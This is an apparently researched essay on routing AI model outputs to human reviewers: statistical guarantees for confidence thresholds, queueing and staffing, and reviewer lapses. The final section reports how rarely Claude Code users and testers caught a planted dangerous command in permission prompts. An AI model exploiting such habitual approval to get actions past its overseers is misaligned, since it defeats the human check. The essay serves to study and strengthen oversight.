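Stopping at the first failure can end the search too early, because very strict thresholds have few graded outputs above them and one unlucky error can make a threshold fail. In one of Brom and Li's tests with a 95% target, Learn then Test released 47% of answers on average. A rule that checked every threshold and took the lowest that passed released 75% and missed the target in only 3.7% of samples, though it has no general guarantee. The shop can make an early stop less likely by starting its list at a threshold with several hundred graded outputs above it. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow the search to start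 from several points, if the shop divides the 5% chance of error among them.

### Conformal risk control and conformal abstention

Conformal risk control, introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), gives a weaker guarantee that usually needs fewer reviews. Each graded output gets a loss, which for the shop would be 1 if the output is released and wrong, and 0 otherwise. The shop then uses the lowest threshold at which

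(released errors in the sample + 1) / (sample size + 1) ≤ limit

With 1,000 labels and a 3% limit, a threshold of 0.85 passes at 23/1,001, or 2.3%, while 0.70 fails at 43/1,001, or 4.3%. The shop can use 0.85 and escalate 2,000 outputs a day.

This result differs from the earlier one for two reasons. First, the loss counts released errors as a share of all outputs, which is lower than their share of released outputs. Second, the guarantee holds only on average, over both the graded sample and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If many shops used the method, their average error rate would be at most 3%, but a shop whose sample happened to contain unusually few errors could exceed that. The second reason matters even when the error rate is measured over all outputs. With 22 released errors in 1,000 outputs, the upper 95% bound on that rate is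 3.1%, so a threshold of 0.85 would narrowly fail a test at 95% confidence.

The method also requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss. This is true of released errors as a share of all outputs, because a higher threshold can only remove errors from the count. It isn't always true of the error rate among released outputs, which would rise if the shop raised its threshold and the newly escalated outputs were correct more often than those still released. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that without this condition the true error rate can exceed the limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to methods whose choice of threshold is stable, meaning roughly that leaving out one graded case barely changes the error.

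Conformal abstention applies the same idea to a language model that can decline to answer. It sets the threshold for declining so that the average rate of wrong answers stays under a limit, and declined questions don't count as errors. In an escalation system, those questions would go to a reviewer. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), in *Trust or Escalate*, contrast such methods, which control an average, with their own, which gives a high-confidence guarantee for the particular sample an organisation has.

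### A guarantee of agreement with people

Jung, Brahman and Choi studied language models as judges that read two texts, such as two summaries of the same post, and say which one people would prefer. The judge gives no verdict if its confidence is below a threshold. The researchers set this threshold by the procedure described above, using an exact upper bound and testing the strictest threshold first. Among the pairs it decides, the judge then agrees with the majority of human annotators at least as often as the user requires, at a chosen level of statistical confidence.

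The confidence score is a form of agreement score called Simulated Annotators. The system gives the model up to five examples of one person's preferences and has it judge a new pair of texts. It repeats this with examples from up to five people, and the score is the average probability for the preferred text. With GPT-4 Turbo on replies from chat assistants, the score had a ROC-AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the probability of a single verdict and 0.55 for stated confidence. The calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.22 to 0.10.

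When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' preferences with random ones, they still got most of the improvement in calibration. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging over several different prompts rather than from simulating people.

They also arranged three judges in a cascade, each with its own certified confidence threshold. Mistral 7B, the cheapest, judges each pair first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the pair goes to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4 Turbo. If none of the three is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. The table shows results from 1,000 random splits of the data, with 500 labels used to set the thresholds at 90% confidence. Coverage is the share of pairs that get a verdict.

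| Method | Summaries, 90% target: coverage | Runs that met the target | Chat replies, 85% target: coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, trusting its probabilities | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, best-looking threshold | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Certified cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The best-looking threshold again failed about half the time, while the certified cascade succeeded about as often as it was designed to. The cascade had almost the same coverage, partly because it used a better confidence score, so the comparison doesn't show how much certification alone reduces coverage.

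A stricter target quickly reduces coverage. *Trust or Escalate* reports that the cascade could judge 96.0% of the summaries at a 70% target, 77.9% at 80%, 55.7% at 90% and 28.9% at 95%. On the chat replies, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people 77.8% of the time when it judged every pair. With an 80% target, one version of the cascade judged 77.6% of pairs at about a fifth of the cost.

These models are now old, and newer ones would probably reach higher coverage. The statistical method doesn't depend on the model, so the shop could use the same design. A cheap model would decide the easy refunds, a stronger one would try the rest, and reviewers would get the cases neither could decide confidently. The guarantee would cover only the models' decisions, not the reviewers'.

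### Testing the model and reviewers together

Chatrath and colleagues set a reliability target for the whole system, including the reviewers. In their test on patient records, they split the 750 audit questions in half. They chose each AI system's threshold on the first half, froze it, and tested it on the second. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability met the target. Because they tested only one threshold per system on the second half, they needed no correction for having tried others, but they could not retest a system that failed on the same questions.

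A threshold that only just meets the target on the first half will often miss it on the second. Chatrath and colleagues therefore chose thresholds by aiming five percentage points above the target. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds chosen with this margin met the target on the second half, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

One of the 16 systems, GLM-5.2, still failed at the 76% target. Its estimated reliability was 76.2% with only 10.9% of cases reviewed, but the lower bound was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro met the target only by sending every case to a reviewer, because it stated just five different levels of confidence and none of the available thresholds was good enough.

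GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, the two almost equally accurate systems from the first section, needed review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases. Both figures come from the held-out half, and both systems qualified. But no one reviewed the escalated cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed reviewers would get 90% of them right, and the difference between the systems depends heavily on this assumption.

| Assumed success of reviewers | Review needed, GPT-5.4 | Review needed, Claude Sonnet 5 |
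|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

With perfect reviewers, the gap almost disappears. Sonnet 5 had the better confidence score, with a ROC-AUC of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4, so the direction of the difference is plausible. Its size is less certain because each system can use only the confidence values it outputs, which makes its review rate move in jumps. Both systems ended up well above the target, at 85.6% for Sonnet 5 and 82.8% for GPT-5.4.

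The assumption also limits how reliable the whole system can be. If reviewers are right 90% of the time and the released answers are less accurate than that, no threshold can make the system more than 90% reliable. To make the assumption easier to check, Chatrath and colleagues report the lowest reviewer success rate at which each system would still qualify. That rate is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. An organisation could measure whether its own reviewers exceed it.

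### Where the guarantees fail

All of these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the graded ones closely enough that shuffling the two groups together would not change the statistics, a condition called exchangeability. The model must also stay the same, as *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) notes, so a threshold's guarantee no longer applies once the shop updates its model.

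A guarantee can fail badly when the inputs change. Brom and Li set a threshold for Jev on English requests with a 95% accuracy target, but it met that target in only 8 of 51 versions of the same requests in other languages. Ordinary typing mistakes also broke guarantees based on clean text. Even on newly collected requests, Learn then Test's guarantee held in only four of six cases.

Smaller changes may do no harm. When Jung and colleagues set thresholds using replies from one group of chat models and tested them on replies from a different group, the cascade still met its targets more than 90% of the time, with slightly lower coverage. But the shop can't know in advance which kind of change it will face, and fraudsters may alter their requests once they learn what the system releases. The shop therefore needs audits after launch even if it certified the system beforehand.

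One group of outputs can also have a much higher error rate than the limit guaranteed for all released outputs. Suppose 300 of the 6,000 outputs released at 0.95 concern gifts, and 24 of these are wrong. The error rate for gifts is 8%, but the overall rate is still 1%. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, about 30 would be released decisions about gifts. Even if all 30 were correct, the upper bound for gifts would be 9.5%, so the shop would have to grade many more gift decisions to certify that group separately.

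Chatrath and colleagues found that, across their 16 systems, "yes" verdicts were right 86% of the time and "no" verdicts 66%, but the average stated confidence was 89% for both. A single threshold would release many wrong "no" verdicts, and a satisfactory overall error rate wouldn't reveal this. A separate threshold for each verdict could help if there were enough labeled examples of each to set it.

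Finally, the guarantee depends on accurate labels. Suppose the shop's ordinary reviewers grade the sample of 1,000, with their usual catch rate of 0.8 and false-overturn rate of 0.05. Of the 600 outputs at or above 0.95, they would flag about five of the six real errors and about 30 correct answers. The shop would see about 35 apparent errors and an upper bound above 7%, so even its strictest threshold would fail.

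Lenient graders create the opposite danger, which is that the shop approves a threshold that lets through too many errors. If they missed half of the errors and never marked a correct answer wrong, then in a sample of 10,000 outputs they would find 210 errors among the 9,000 released at 0.70. The upper bound would be 2.6%, and the shop would approve the threshold even though the true error rate was 4.7%. Labeling more outputs would tighten the bound but wouldn't correct for the missed errors. It would be better to have two people grade each output independently and a third settle any disagreement.

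Some cases have no clear right answer. In Jung and colleagues' study, an average of 90% of annotators chose the majority's preference on pairs that the cascade judged, compared with 82% on pairs that it declined to judge. The cascade guarantees agreement with that majority, which may be the best possible standard for matters of taste. On a refund decision, however, the majority of graders could be wrong because they misread the returns policy.

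## Fitting escalations to the reviewers available

The escalation threshold has to suit the number of reviewers as well as the costs and error limits used to set it in the last two sections. Those thresholds were chosen as if a reviewer were always free to take the next case.

### From a threshold to a number of reviewers

Suppose a review takes five minutes and each reviewer spends six hours of an eight-hour day on reviews. One reviewer can then complete 72 reviews a day.

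| Threshold | Reviews a day | Hours of review | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1,000 | 83 | 14 |
| 0.85 | 2,000 | 167 | 28 |
| 0.95 | 4,000 | 333 | 56 |

At $3 a review, each reviewer costs the shop $216 a day. The table leaves out compulsory reviews and spot checks of released outputs, which also need staff.

The calculation has to use productive hours rather than paid hours. If the shop assumed eight hours of reviewing a day, it would hire 21 people for a threshold of 0.85. They would complete 1,512 reviews a day, and the queue would grow by 488 cases a day. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that Facebook used to simulate its content-moderation queues, and lists measuring productive time as one of the main difficulties. One of its methods is to subtract periods when a reviewer's mouse and keyboard are inactive.

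### Why queues form even with enough staff

A threshold of 0.85 produces an average of 2,000 escalations a day, slightly fewer than the 2,016 reviews that 28 reviewers can complete. But even if customers send their requests independently, chance alone will push the number of escalations above 2,016 on more than a third of days. On quieter days the reviewers run out of work, and they can't save the spare time for a busy day.

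The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, with cases arriving at random and reviews varying randomly in length. If *u* is the share of the reviewer's capacity in use, the average wait before a review starts is

wait = average review time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

With five-minute reviews, the wait is 20 minutes at 80% of capacity, 95 minutes at 95%, and more than eight hours at 99%. Going from 80% to 95% adds less than a fifth to the reviewer's work but makes the wait nearly five times as long.

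A team that shares one queue has much shorter waits, because each case goes to whoever is free first, but the wait still rises steeply near full capacity. The shop's 28 reviewers would be busy 99% of the time, and the equivalent formula for teams gives a long-run average wait of 21 minutes. With 30 reviewers, the average would be about 80 seconds. If each hour that a case waits costs the shop $1 in complaints and lost business, the two extra reviewers save about $670 a day and cost $432.

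Makhijani and colleagues give a similar example from their simulator. Moving one queue of posts to a team in Texas increased the total hours of work by only 3%, while reviewer hours stayed the same. The share of capacity in use rose from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time from a post's arrival to a decision rose about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343.

### Three ways to handle a hard day

Suppose a courier's tracking system fails, and many more requests than usual arrive without a delivery date, like the one for the kettle. The model's scores fall, so 3,000 of the day's 10,000 outputs score below 0.85 instead of 2,000. From the lowest band to the highest, the bands now hold 700, 900, 1,400, 2,000 and 5,000 outputs, with the same accuracy in each band as before. The shop has 28 reviewers and could respond in three ways:

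- keep the threshold at 0.85
- review the 2,000 outputs with the lowest scores, whatever those scores are
- lower the threshold when the backlog grows, in this case to 0.70 at midday

| Rule | Escalated | Still waiting at the end of the day | Errors among released outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 3,000 | 984 | 210 of 7,000 (3.0%) |
| Fixed number of reviews | 2,000 | 0 | 410 of 8,000 (5.1%) |
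| Moving threshold | 2,300 | 284 | 350 of 7,700 (4.5%) |

The fixed threshold protects the quality of released outputs but makes customers wait. Since the team can do only 16 extra reviews on an average day, it would need about 62 working days to clear the backlog. With 30 reviewers, the backlog would be 840 cases and take just over five days to clear. Pressing reviewers to work faster might make their reviews worse, as the next section discusses.

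A fixed number of reviews prevents a backlog, but the shop releases almost twice as many errors on the day when the model most needs checking. The shop must also either wait until the end of the day to find the 2,000 lowest scores or guess a threshold as it goes. On an easy day, reviewers get cases that hardly need review. If only 1,200 outputs scored below 0.85, the other 800 reviews would come from the band that is 92% correct. With a catch rate of 0.8 and a false-overturn rate of 0.05, those 800 reviews would save only about $430 before wages, because reviewers would correct about 51 wrong answers but spoil about 37 right ones.

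With a moving threshold, some customers wait and some extra errors get through, but reviewers can clear the backlog in under two hours the next morning if the threshold stays at 0.70 and the day is otherwise normal. The threshold can also rise when reviewers are idle, but not above 0.94, because beyond that point these reviewers add more errors than they remove.

An organisation with a strict error limit has fewer rules to choose from. Under the 3% limit from the previous section, only the fixed threshold is acceptable on the hard day, so the shop would have to hire more people or let customers wait. None of the three rules helps if the model makes more errors on the day's requests but its confidence scores don't fall.

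### Calculating the threshold from the backlog

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) extend Chow's rule to derive how far the threshold should fall as the backlog grows. As before, *p* is the chance that the model's answer is right and *L* is the cost of an error. The number of cases already waiting is *b*, and *M*(*b*) is the marginal cost of adding one more.

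Releasing the answer still costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, but escalating it now costs *M*(*b*) instead of a fixed amount. Escalation is therefore cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *L* > *M*(*b*), which rearranges to

escalate when *p* < 1 − *M*(*b*)/*L*

*M*(*b*) includes the costs of the review, the new case's wait, and any delay to later cases. If the new case neither waits nor delays later cases, only the review cost remains, and the rule is the same as Chow's.

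For a rough calculation, suppose no more cases arrive until the shop has cleared its queue. The 28 reviewers complete 336 reviews an hour, waiting costs $1 an hour, a review costs $3 and an error costs $30. *M*(*b*) is then $3 plus $1 for each hour the new case will wait. The last column is for the shop's usual reviewers.

| Cases waiting | Wait for a new case | *M*(*b*) | Threshold, perfect reviewers | Threshold, fallible reviewers |
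|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | $3 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 1,008 | 3 hours | $6 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 2,016 | 6 hours | $9 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, and so does the fourth column. The last column instead uses the formula for fallible reviewers from the section on costs, with *M*(*b*)/*L* in place of *r*. Releasing the kettle answer, which scored 0.78, costs $6.60 on average, so with perfect reviewers the shop should escalate it if the wait is less than 3.6 hours. Fallible reviewers would save only $4.11 on average, which lowers the limit to about 1.1 hours.

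In reality, more cases will arrive before the queue clears, and the new case will delay some of them. The true *M*(*b*) is therefore higher than in the table, and the threshold is lower. Saketos and colleagues calculate it by working backwards from the end of a fixed period. For each possible backlog, they find the choice with the lower loss at the last step, then use those losses to find the better choice at the step before, and so on.

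### Tests on questions with known answers

Saketos and colleagues tested their rule on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (NuminaMath) and medical exam questions (MedMCQA). Two small Qwen models answered each question 20 times, and agreement among the answers served as the confidence score. A new question arrived every round, but the experts had only a 35% chance of finishing a case in that round. The queue could hold eight cases. The penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per case for each round of waiting.

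Waiting costs grow faster than the queue. If *h* is the cost of one case waiting for one round, and *μ* is the chance that the experts finish a case in a round, the expected cost of clearing *b* cases is

*h* × *b*(*b* + 1) / (2*μ*)

In the tests, the penalty would be about 0.86 for clearing four cases and about 3.1 for clearing eight, as much as for three errors. In the last round, the threshold formula gives 0.69 with an empty queue but only 0.09 with seven cases waiting.

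The system had no accuracy figures for the model in advance, so it estimated the model's accuracy at each level of agreement from completed reviews. Until it had enough reviews, it used a low estimate, which made it escalate more and learn faster. A later section covers the problems of learning only from reviewed cases. Saketos and colleagues measured regret, the extra cost compared with the best possible policy when the true accuracies are known.

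Over 100,000 questions, a version of their method had the lowest regret for all six pairs of model and question set. On the two mathematical sets, a simpler rule that accounted for the queue but treated the agreement score as a calibrated probability did about as well as their standard method. On MedMCQA, where agreement was a poor predictor of accuracy, the simpler rule had 20 to 65 times the regret of their best version. Even when all 20 answers agreed there, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A threshold that moves with the backlog depends on calibration, as Chow's rule does.

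Methods that ignored the queue generally did much worse when the experts couldn't keep up, but were competitive when the experts reviewed every case immediately. The "experts" were the correct answers supplied with the questions, so no people took part. The average review time was also the same for every case, whereas real reviewers may need longer for cases that are hard for the model.

### Earlier work on content moderation

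The idea of weighing each escalation against the queue comes partly from research on social media. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in mid-2023 and had about 15,000 reviewers, or one for every four million monthly posts. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the usual practice as sending reviewers the posts whose estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed thresholds.

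Lykouris and Weng show why this fails with an example. One post arrives in every period, all the posts look alike to the model, and the reviewer can finish one post every two periods on average. Because the posts look alike, a fixed threshold either sends none of them, leaving the reviewer with nothing to do, or sends all of them, making the queue grow without limit. A rule that stops escalating when the queue is long and restarts when it shortens would get about half of the posts reviewed.

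Their rule escalates a post when

*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*

Here *r* is the expected harm per period if the model's decision stands, *ℓ* is the number of periods in which people will see the post, and *Q* is the number of similar posts already waiting. The setting *β* determines how much avoided harm justifies a longer queue.

They tested this in a simulation with two types of post, one borderline and the other usually harmless. Nine reviewers were on duty four-fifths of the time, and two the rest of the time. When posts stayed visible for 500 periods and *β* was at the paper's default setting, the system escalated a borderline post only if five or fewer of that type were waiting. For the usually harmless type, the limit was one or fewer. The rule's average regret stayed close to zero whether posts were visible for 50 periods or 500, while the regret of five other policies generally grew in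 proportion to that time. One of the five adjusted its escalations to the expected number of posts and the number of reviewers on duty, but not to the actual backlog, which suggests that a system should track the queue as well as staffing.

On the platform, the model's decision takes effect while the post waits, so a harmful post may stay up until someone reviews it. At the shop, by contrast, nothing happens until the review, so a delay leaves the customer waiting for a refund. Lykouris and Weng also assume that reviewers make no mistakes.

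### Sharing cases among several reviewers

So far the shop's reviewers have been interchangeable, but real reviewers have different strengths. Suppose Asha and Ben each have time for one more case, with the following chances of deciding it correctly.

| | Delivery dispute | Suspected fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Asha | 95% | 90% |
| Ben | 90% | 60% |

If the system assigns the delivery dispute first, to the better reviewer, Asha gets it and Ben has to take the fraud case. They will get 1.55 of the two cases right on average. If the system assigns both cases together, it can give the fraud case to Asha and the dispute to Ben, which raises the average to 1.80.

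Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, assign cases in batches. One model estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent. Another estimates each reviewer's chance of being right about it, using past cases that each had a decision from only one reviewer. An optimisation program then assigns the batch to maximise the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding anyone's case limit. Training gives more weight to the more expensive kind of error. The limits can change from batch to batch without retraining, so the system can cope with holidays and sick leave.

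They tested the method on applications for bank accounts, with nine simulated fraud analysts and six combinations of alert volume and error costs. The method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%, apparently compared with a method that gives each case to the best analyst with time left. That other method also trained a separate model for each analyst, so the test doesn't show how much of the reduction came from assigning cases together. The published costs were 1% to 19% lower than with random assignment. In the combination with the 1% reduction, the method was not reliably better than random assignment, and its predictions of which analysts would be right were no better than guesses.

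The system had about 2,900 past decisions from each analyst. A reviewer at the shop would produce that many in about 40 days, but the simulated analysts had fixed habits, while real ones learn and get tired. The test also assigned roughly a tenth of the cases to the model and a tenth to each analyst, so it can't be used to decide how many cases to automate.

Alves and colleagues warn that assigning cases this way may be unfair to good reviewers. If the system gives the hardest cases to the best reviewer, that reviewer's accuracy will look worse than it is. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would allow fair comparisons and provide data for retraining.

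### Choosing which case to review first

When reviewers can't get to every case, the one with the lowest confidence score may be the wrong one to review first. A mistake on it may cost little, the review may take a long time, or the reviewer may be unable to settle it. Here are three requests, each with the average amount a review saves before subtracting the reviewer's wages.

| Request | Score | Cost of an error | Review time | Saving per review | Saving per minute |
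|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery record lost by the carrier | 0.50 | $30 | 5 minutes | $3.00 | $0.60 |
| Kettle | 0.78 | $30 | 5 minutes | $4.11 | $0.82 |
| Laptop | 0.90 | $400 | 10 minutes | $14.00 | $1.40 |

The order is the reverse of the one based on the scores. For the lost record, the reviewer can only guess, with a catch rate of 0.5 and a false-overturn rate of 0.3. The laptop case takes twice as long to review as the others, but an error on it would cost much more.

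*Risk Is Not Review Value* tests a similar ranking, which multiplies the chance that an answer is wrong by how easily a reviewer could correct it and by how serious the error would be, then divides by the cost of the review. The test used 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, of which at most 144 could be reviewed.

Ranking by risk left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by value left 60.0%. No ranking could have left less than 60% unreviewed, because 144 reviews can cover at most 144 of the 360 wrong answers. Of all 360 wrong answers, 88.1% remained uncorrected after review when ranked by risk and 71.6% when ranked by value, or about 43 corrections compared with 102.

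This advantage depends heavily on assumed values. The researchers chose by hand how correctable each kind of error was, from 1.00 for a wrong number to 0.09 for a claim that went beyond its evidence. They then used fixed rules to decide which errors counted as corrected. Those rules also favoured wrong numbers and never counted overstated claims as corrected, so ranking by value scored well partly because it shared an assumption with the measure. When the researchers raised the two ratings behind each correctability value by 0.2, the advantage vanished. Ranking by value left 88.8% of wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 88.1% for ranking by risk. With random changes of up to 0.3, ranking by value still did better in 84% of trials.

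Ranking by value also left more of the serious errors unreviewed. The share of errors left unreviewed, weighted by severity, rose from 54.9% to 66.8%, and the ranking selected none of the overstated claims for review. The test involved no human reviewers, and people might have corrected some of the errors that the rules treated as uncorrectable. This is a reason for the shop to measure catch rates for different kinds of request before using those rates to rank the queue.

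Any ranking by value can leave low-value cases, such as a refund on an $8 phone case, waiting indefinitely. Makhijani and colleagues describe two remedies. One raises a case's priority as its wait grows, so fewer cases wait longer than promised, but urgent cases wait longer. The other reserves a share of reviewers' time for less important queues. In their simulation, reserving 40% of the time for a less important queue reduced the total value of reviews when reviewers were scarce, but increased it when there were more reviewers.

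## Reviewer fatigue and lapses of attention

The shop example has so far usually assumed that reviewers catch 80% of the wrong answers they see, however many cases they get. Real reviewers may do much worse. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If the shop's reviewers had the *EduPanel* rates, a $3 review would be worthwhile only for answers with less than a 63% chance of being right, instead of 82%.

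A reviewer may miss an error because they have been reviewing for too long, have too little time for each case, rarely see errors, or have fallen into the habit of approving. These causes can occur together, but they need different remedies. A shorter session won't help someone who has only two minutes per case. Most of the evidence comes from radiology, airport security and patent examination, which don't involve language models.

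### Decline over a session

The vigilance decrement is the tendency of people to get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them. Researchers first noticed it in radar operators during the Second World War and have reproduced it many times in laboratories. But Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found only four earlier studies of it in people doing their real jobs. Their own study is in the last row of the table.

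| Work | What the researchers compared | Change in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime radar | Time into the shift | Fell after 30 to 45 minutes |
| Air traffic radar, 16 operators | Time on task, with simulated data mixed into live traffic | No decline |
| Airport baggage screening | 20-minute sessions and sessions of up to 60 minutes | No difference |
| Breast screening in Norway, 148 radiologists | Position of a case since the last break | Fell by 5% over 100 cases |
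| Breast screening in England, 360 readers | Position of a case since the last break | No decline over 200 cases |

The English study used mammograms from almost 1.07 million women, each read independently by two experts. The share of cancers that readers found did not change over 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most readers over two hours. Over those cases, the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. For about half of the women, the two readers went through the same cases in opposite orders. The pattern appeared for both readers, so differences between the early and late cases don't fully explain it.

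The study's confidence interval still allows the odds of finding a cancer to fall by up to about 11% over 100 cases, so a drop like the one in Norway is possible. The Norwegian radiologists also raised 19% fewer false alarms by then. Both results could come from a change in the readers' criterion (how much evidence they want before they call a woman back) rather than a loss of skill.

A similar change at the shop would make reviewers confirm more of the model's answers late in a session, which could do more damage than it did in the screening study. Only about 1% of the women had cancer, so greater reluctance mostly prevented false alarms, whereas 34% of the model's answers in the shop's queue are wrong at a threshold of 0.85. The English readers could also set their own pace and stop when tired, while a reviewer with 72 cases to finish by the end of the day has less freedom to do so.

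### Too little time for each case

The best evidence on time pressure comes from the US patent office, where examiners get less time for each application when they are promoted. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through these promotions, using over one million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Each step up in pay grade cuts the time per application by 10% to 15%, so examiners at the highest grade in the study get roughly half as much time as those at the lowest.

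As the time halved, the share of applications that examiners granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents.

Supervisors assign applications to examiners roughly at random within a technology group, and some promotions raise pay without cutting the time allowed per application. Frakes and Wasserman could therefore separate the effect of time from the effects of experience and of promotion itself. They couldn't observe which patents were invalid, so they checked whether the inventions that examiners approved also won patents in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. After the promotions that cut time, the approved inventions were less likely to win patents there.

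The shortage of time pushed examiners toward granting patents. US law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who can't put together a case against it has to approve it. At the shop, the equivalent is to confirm the model's answer, especially if reviewers have to give a written reason whenever they change one. The size of the effect may be very different, because examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application and the shop's reviewers spend five minutes.

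On the hard day in the previous section, 28 reviewers received 3,000 cases instead of the usual 2,000. To finish them all, they would have to cut each review to 3.4 minutes. If they reviewed only the 2,000 lowest-scoring cases at their normal speed, 639 of the day's decisions would be wrong. Assuming the false-overturn rate stayed at 5%, reviewing all 3,000 at the faster pace would leave fewer errors only if the catch rate stayed above about 69%.

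Hiring more reviewers may only postpone the problem. Naito (2026) shows in *Flow-by-Flow* that if total review work grows by 30% a year, doubling a team's capacity gives it only 2.6 more years before it runs short of time. The 30% figure is illustrative, and the argument is about work such as patent examination, where anyone can submit more.

### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, collected 62 comparisons from 29 publications and report that miss rates can rise from 10% to between 30% and 40% when targets become rarer and nothing else changes.

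An earlier meta-analysis attributed the higher miss rate for rare targets mainly to searchers wanting more evidence before they report one, which also leads them to raise fewer false alarms. They can still tell targets from other objects as well as before. They may also stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes research in which people looked at fewer objects in each image as targets became rarer.

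Training doesn't prevent this effect, since radiologists and airport security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such increase, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

The prevalence effect also depends on whether people learn how well they did. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which the effect appeared only when participants got feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people became more willing to report a target as targets grew rarer. The shop's reviewers seldom find out that they have confirmed a wrong answer, so they may be less prone to the effect than most laboratory participants.

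At a threshold of 0.70, 48% of the shop's escalated outputs are wrong, close to the usual laboratory baseline of 50%. At 0.95, 21% are wrong, within the 1% to 30% range that Caruso and colleagues count as low prevalence. The fourfold increase in misses occurred when prevalence dropped to 1%, so the effect on the shop's queue would probably be much smaller. The risk is greater in spot checks of released outputs. At a threshold of 0.85, only 2.75% of those are wrong, and a person who grades hundreds of them may start to expect every answer to be right.

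### How more review can leave more errors

Suppose the catch rate falls as the shop raises its threshold, because errors become rarer and reviewers have more cases to review. The catch rates in this table are assumed.

| Threshold | Reviews | Wrong outputs in the queue | Assumed catch rate | Errors corrected | Errors missed | Errors released | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1,000 | 480 | 85% | 408 | 72 | 420 | 492 |
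| 0.85 | 2,000 | 680 | 75% | 510 | 170 | 220 | 390 |
| 0.95 | 4,000 | 840 | 50% | 420 | 420 | 60 | 480 |

When the number of reviews rises from 2,000 to 4,000, the reviewed outputs contain 160 more errors, but reviewers correct 90 fewer in total. The extra reviews would reduce the number of remaining errors only if the catch rate stayed above about 61%.

The table leaves out correct answers that reviewers change to wrong ones. If the false-overturn rate were 5% in all three cases, the total errors remaining would be 518, 456 and 638. However, reviewers who become more reluctant to change an answer should also overturn fewer correct ones. If that reluctance explained the whole fall in the catch rate, then under the standard model of such decisions the false-overturn rate would be 5%, 2.2% and 0.4%, and the totals would be 518, 420 and 492. On either assumption, 2,000 reviews leave the fewest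 errors.

They aren't necessarily the cheapest choice. With $3 reviews and $30 errors, a threshold of 0.70 would cost $1,140 a day less than 0.85 if the false-overturn rate stayed at 5%, and about the same if it fell. The earlier sweep favoured 0.85 because it used the same catch rate at every threshold. The shop should therefore measure the catch rate on the queue it plans to use, since a pilot at 0.70 might overestimate the catch rate at 0.95.

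### Habitual approval

A person who approves the same kind of request all day may stop reading the requests. Coding agents provide the best data on this, because many ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

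A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, since most of the commands are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may need changes more often.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

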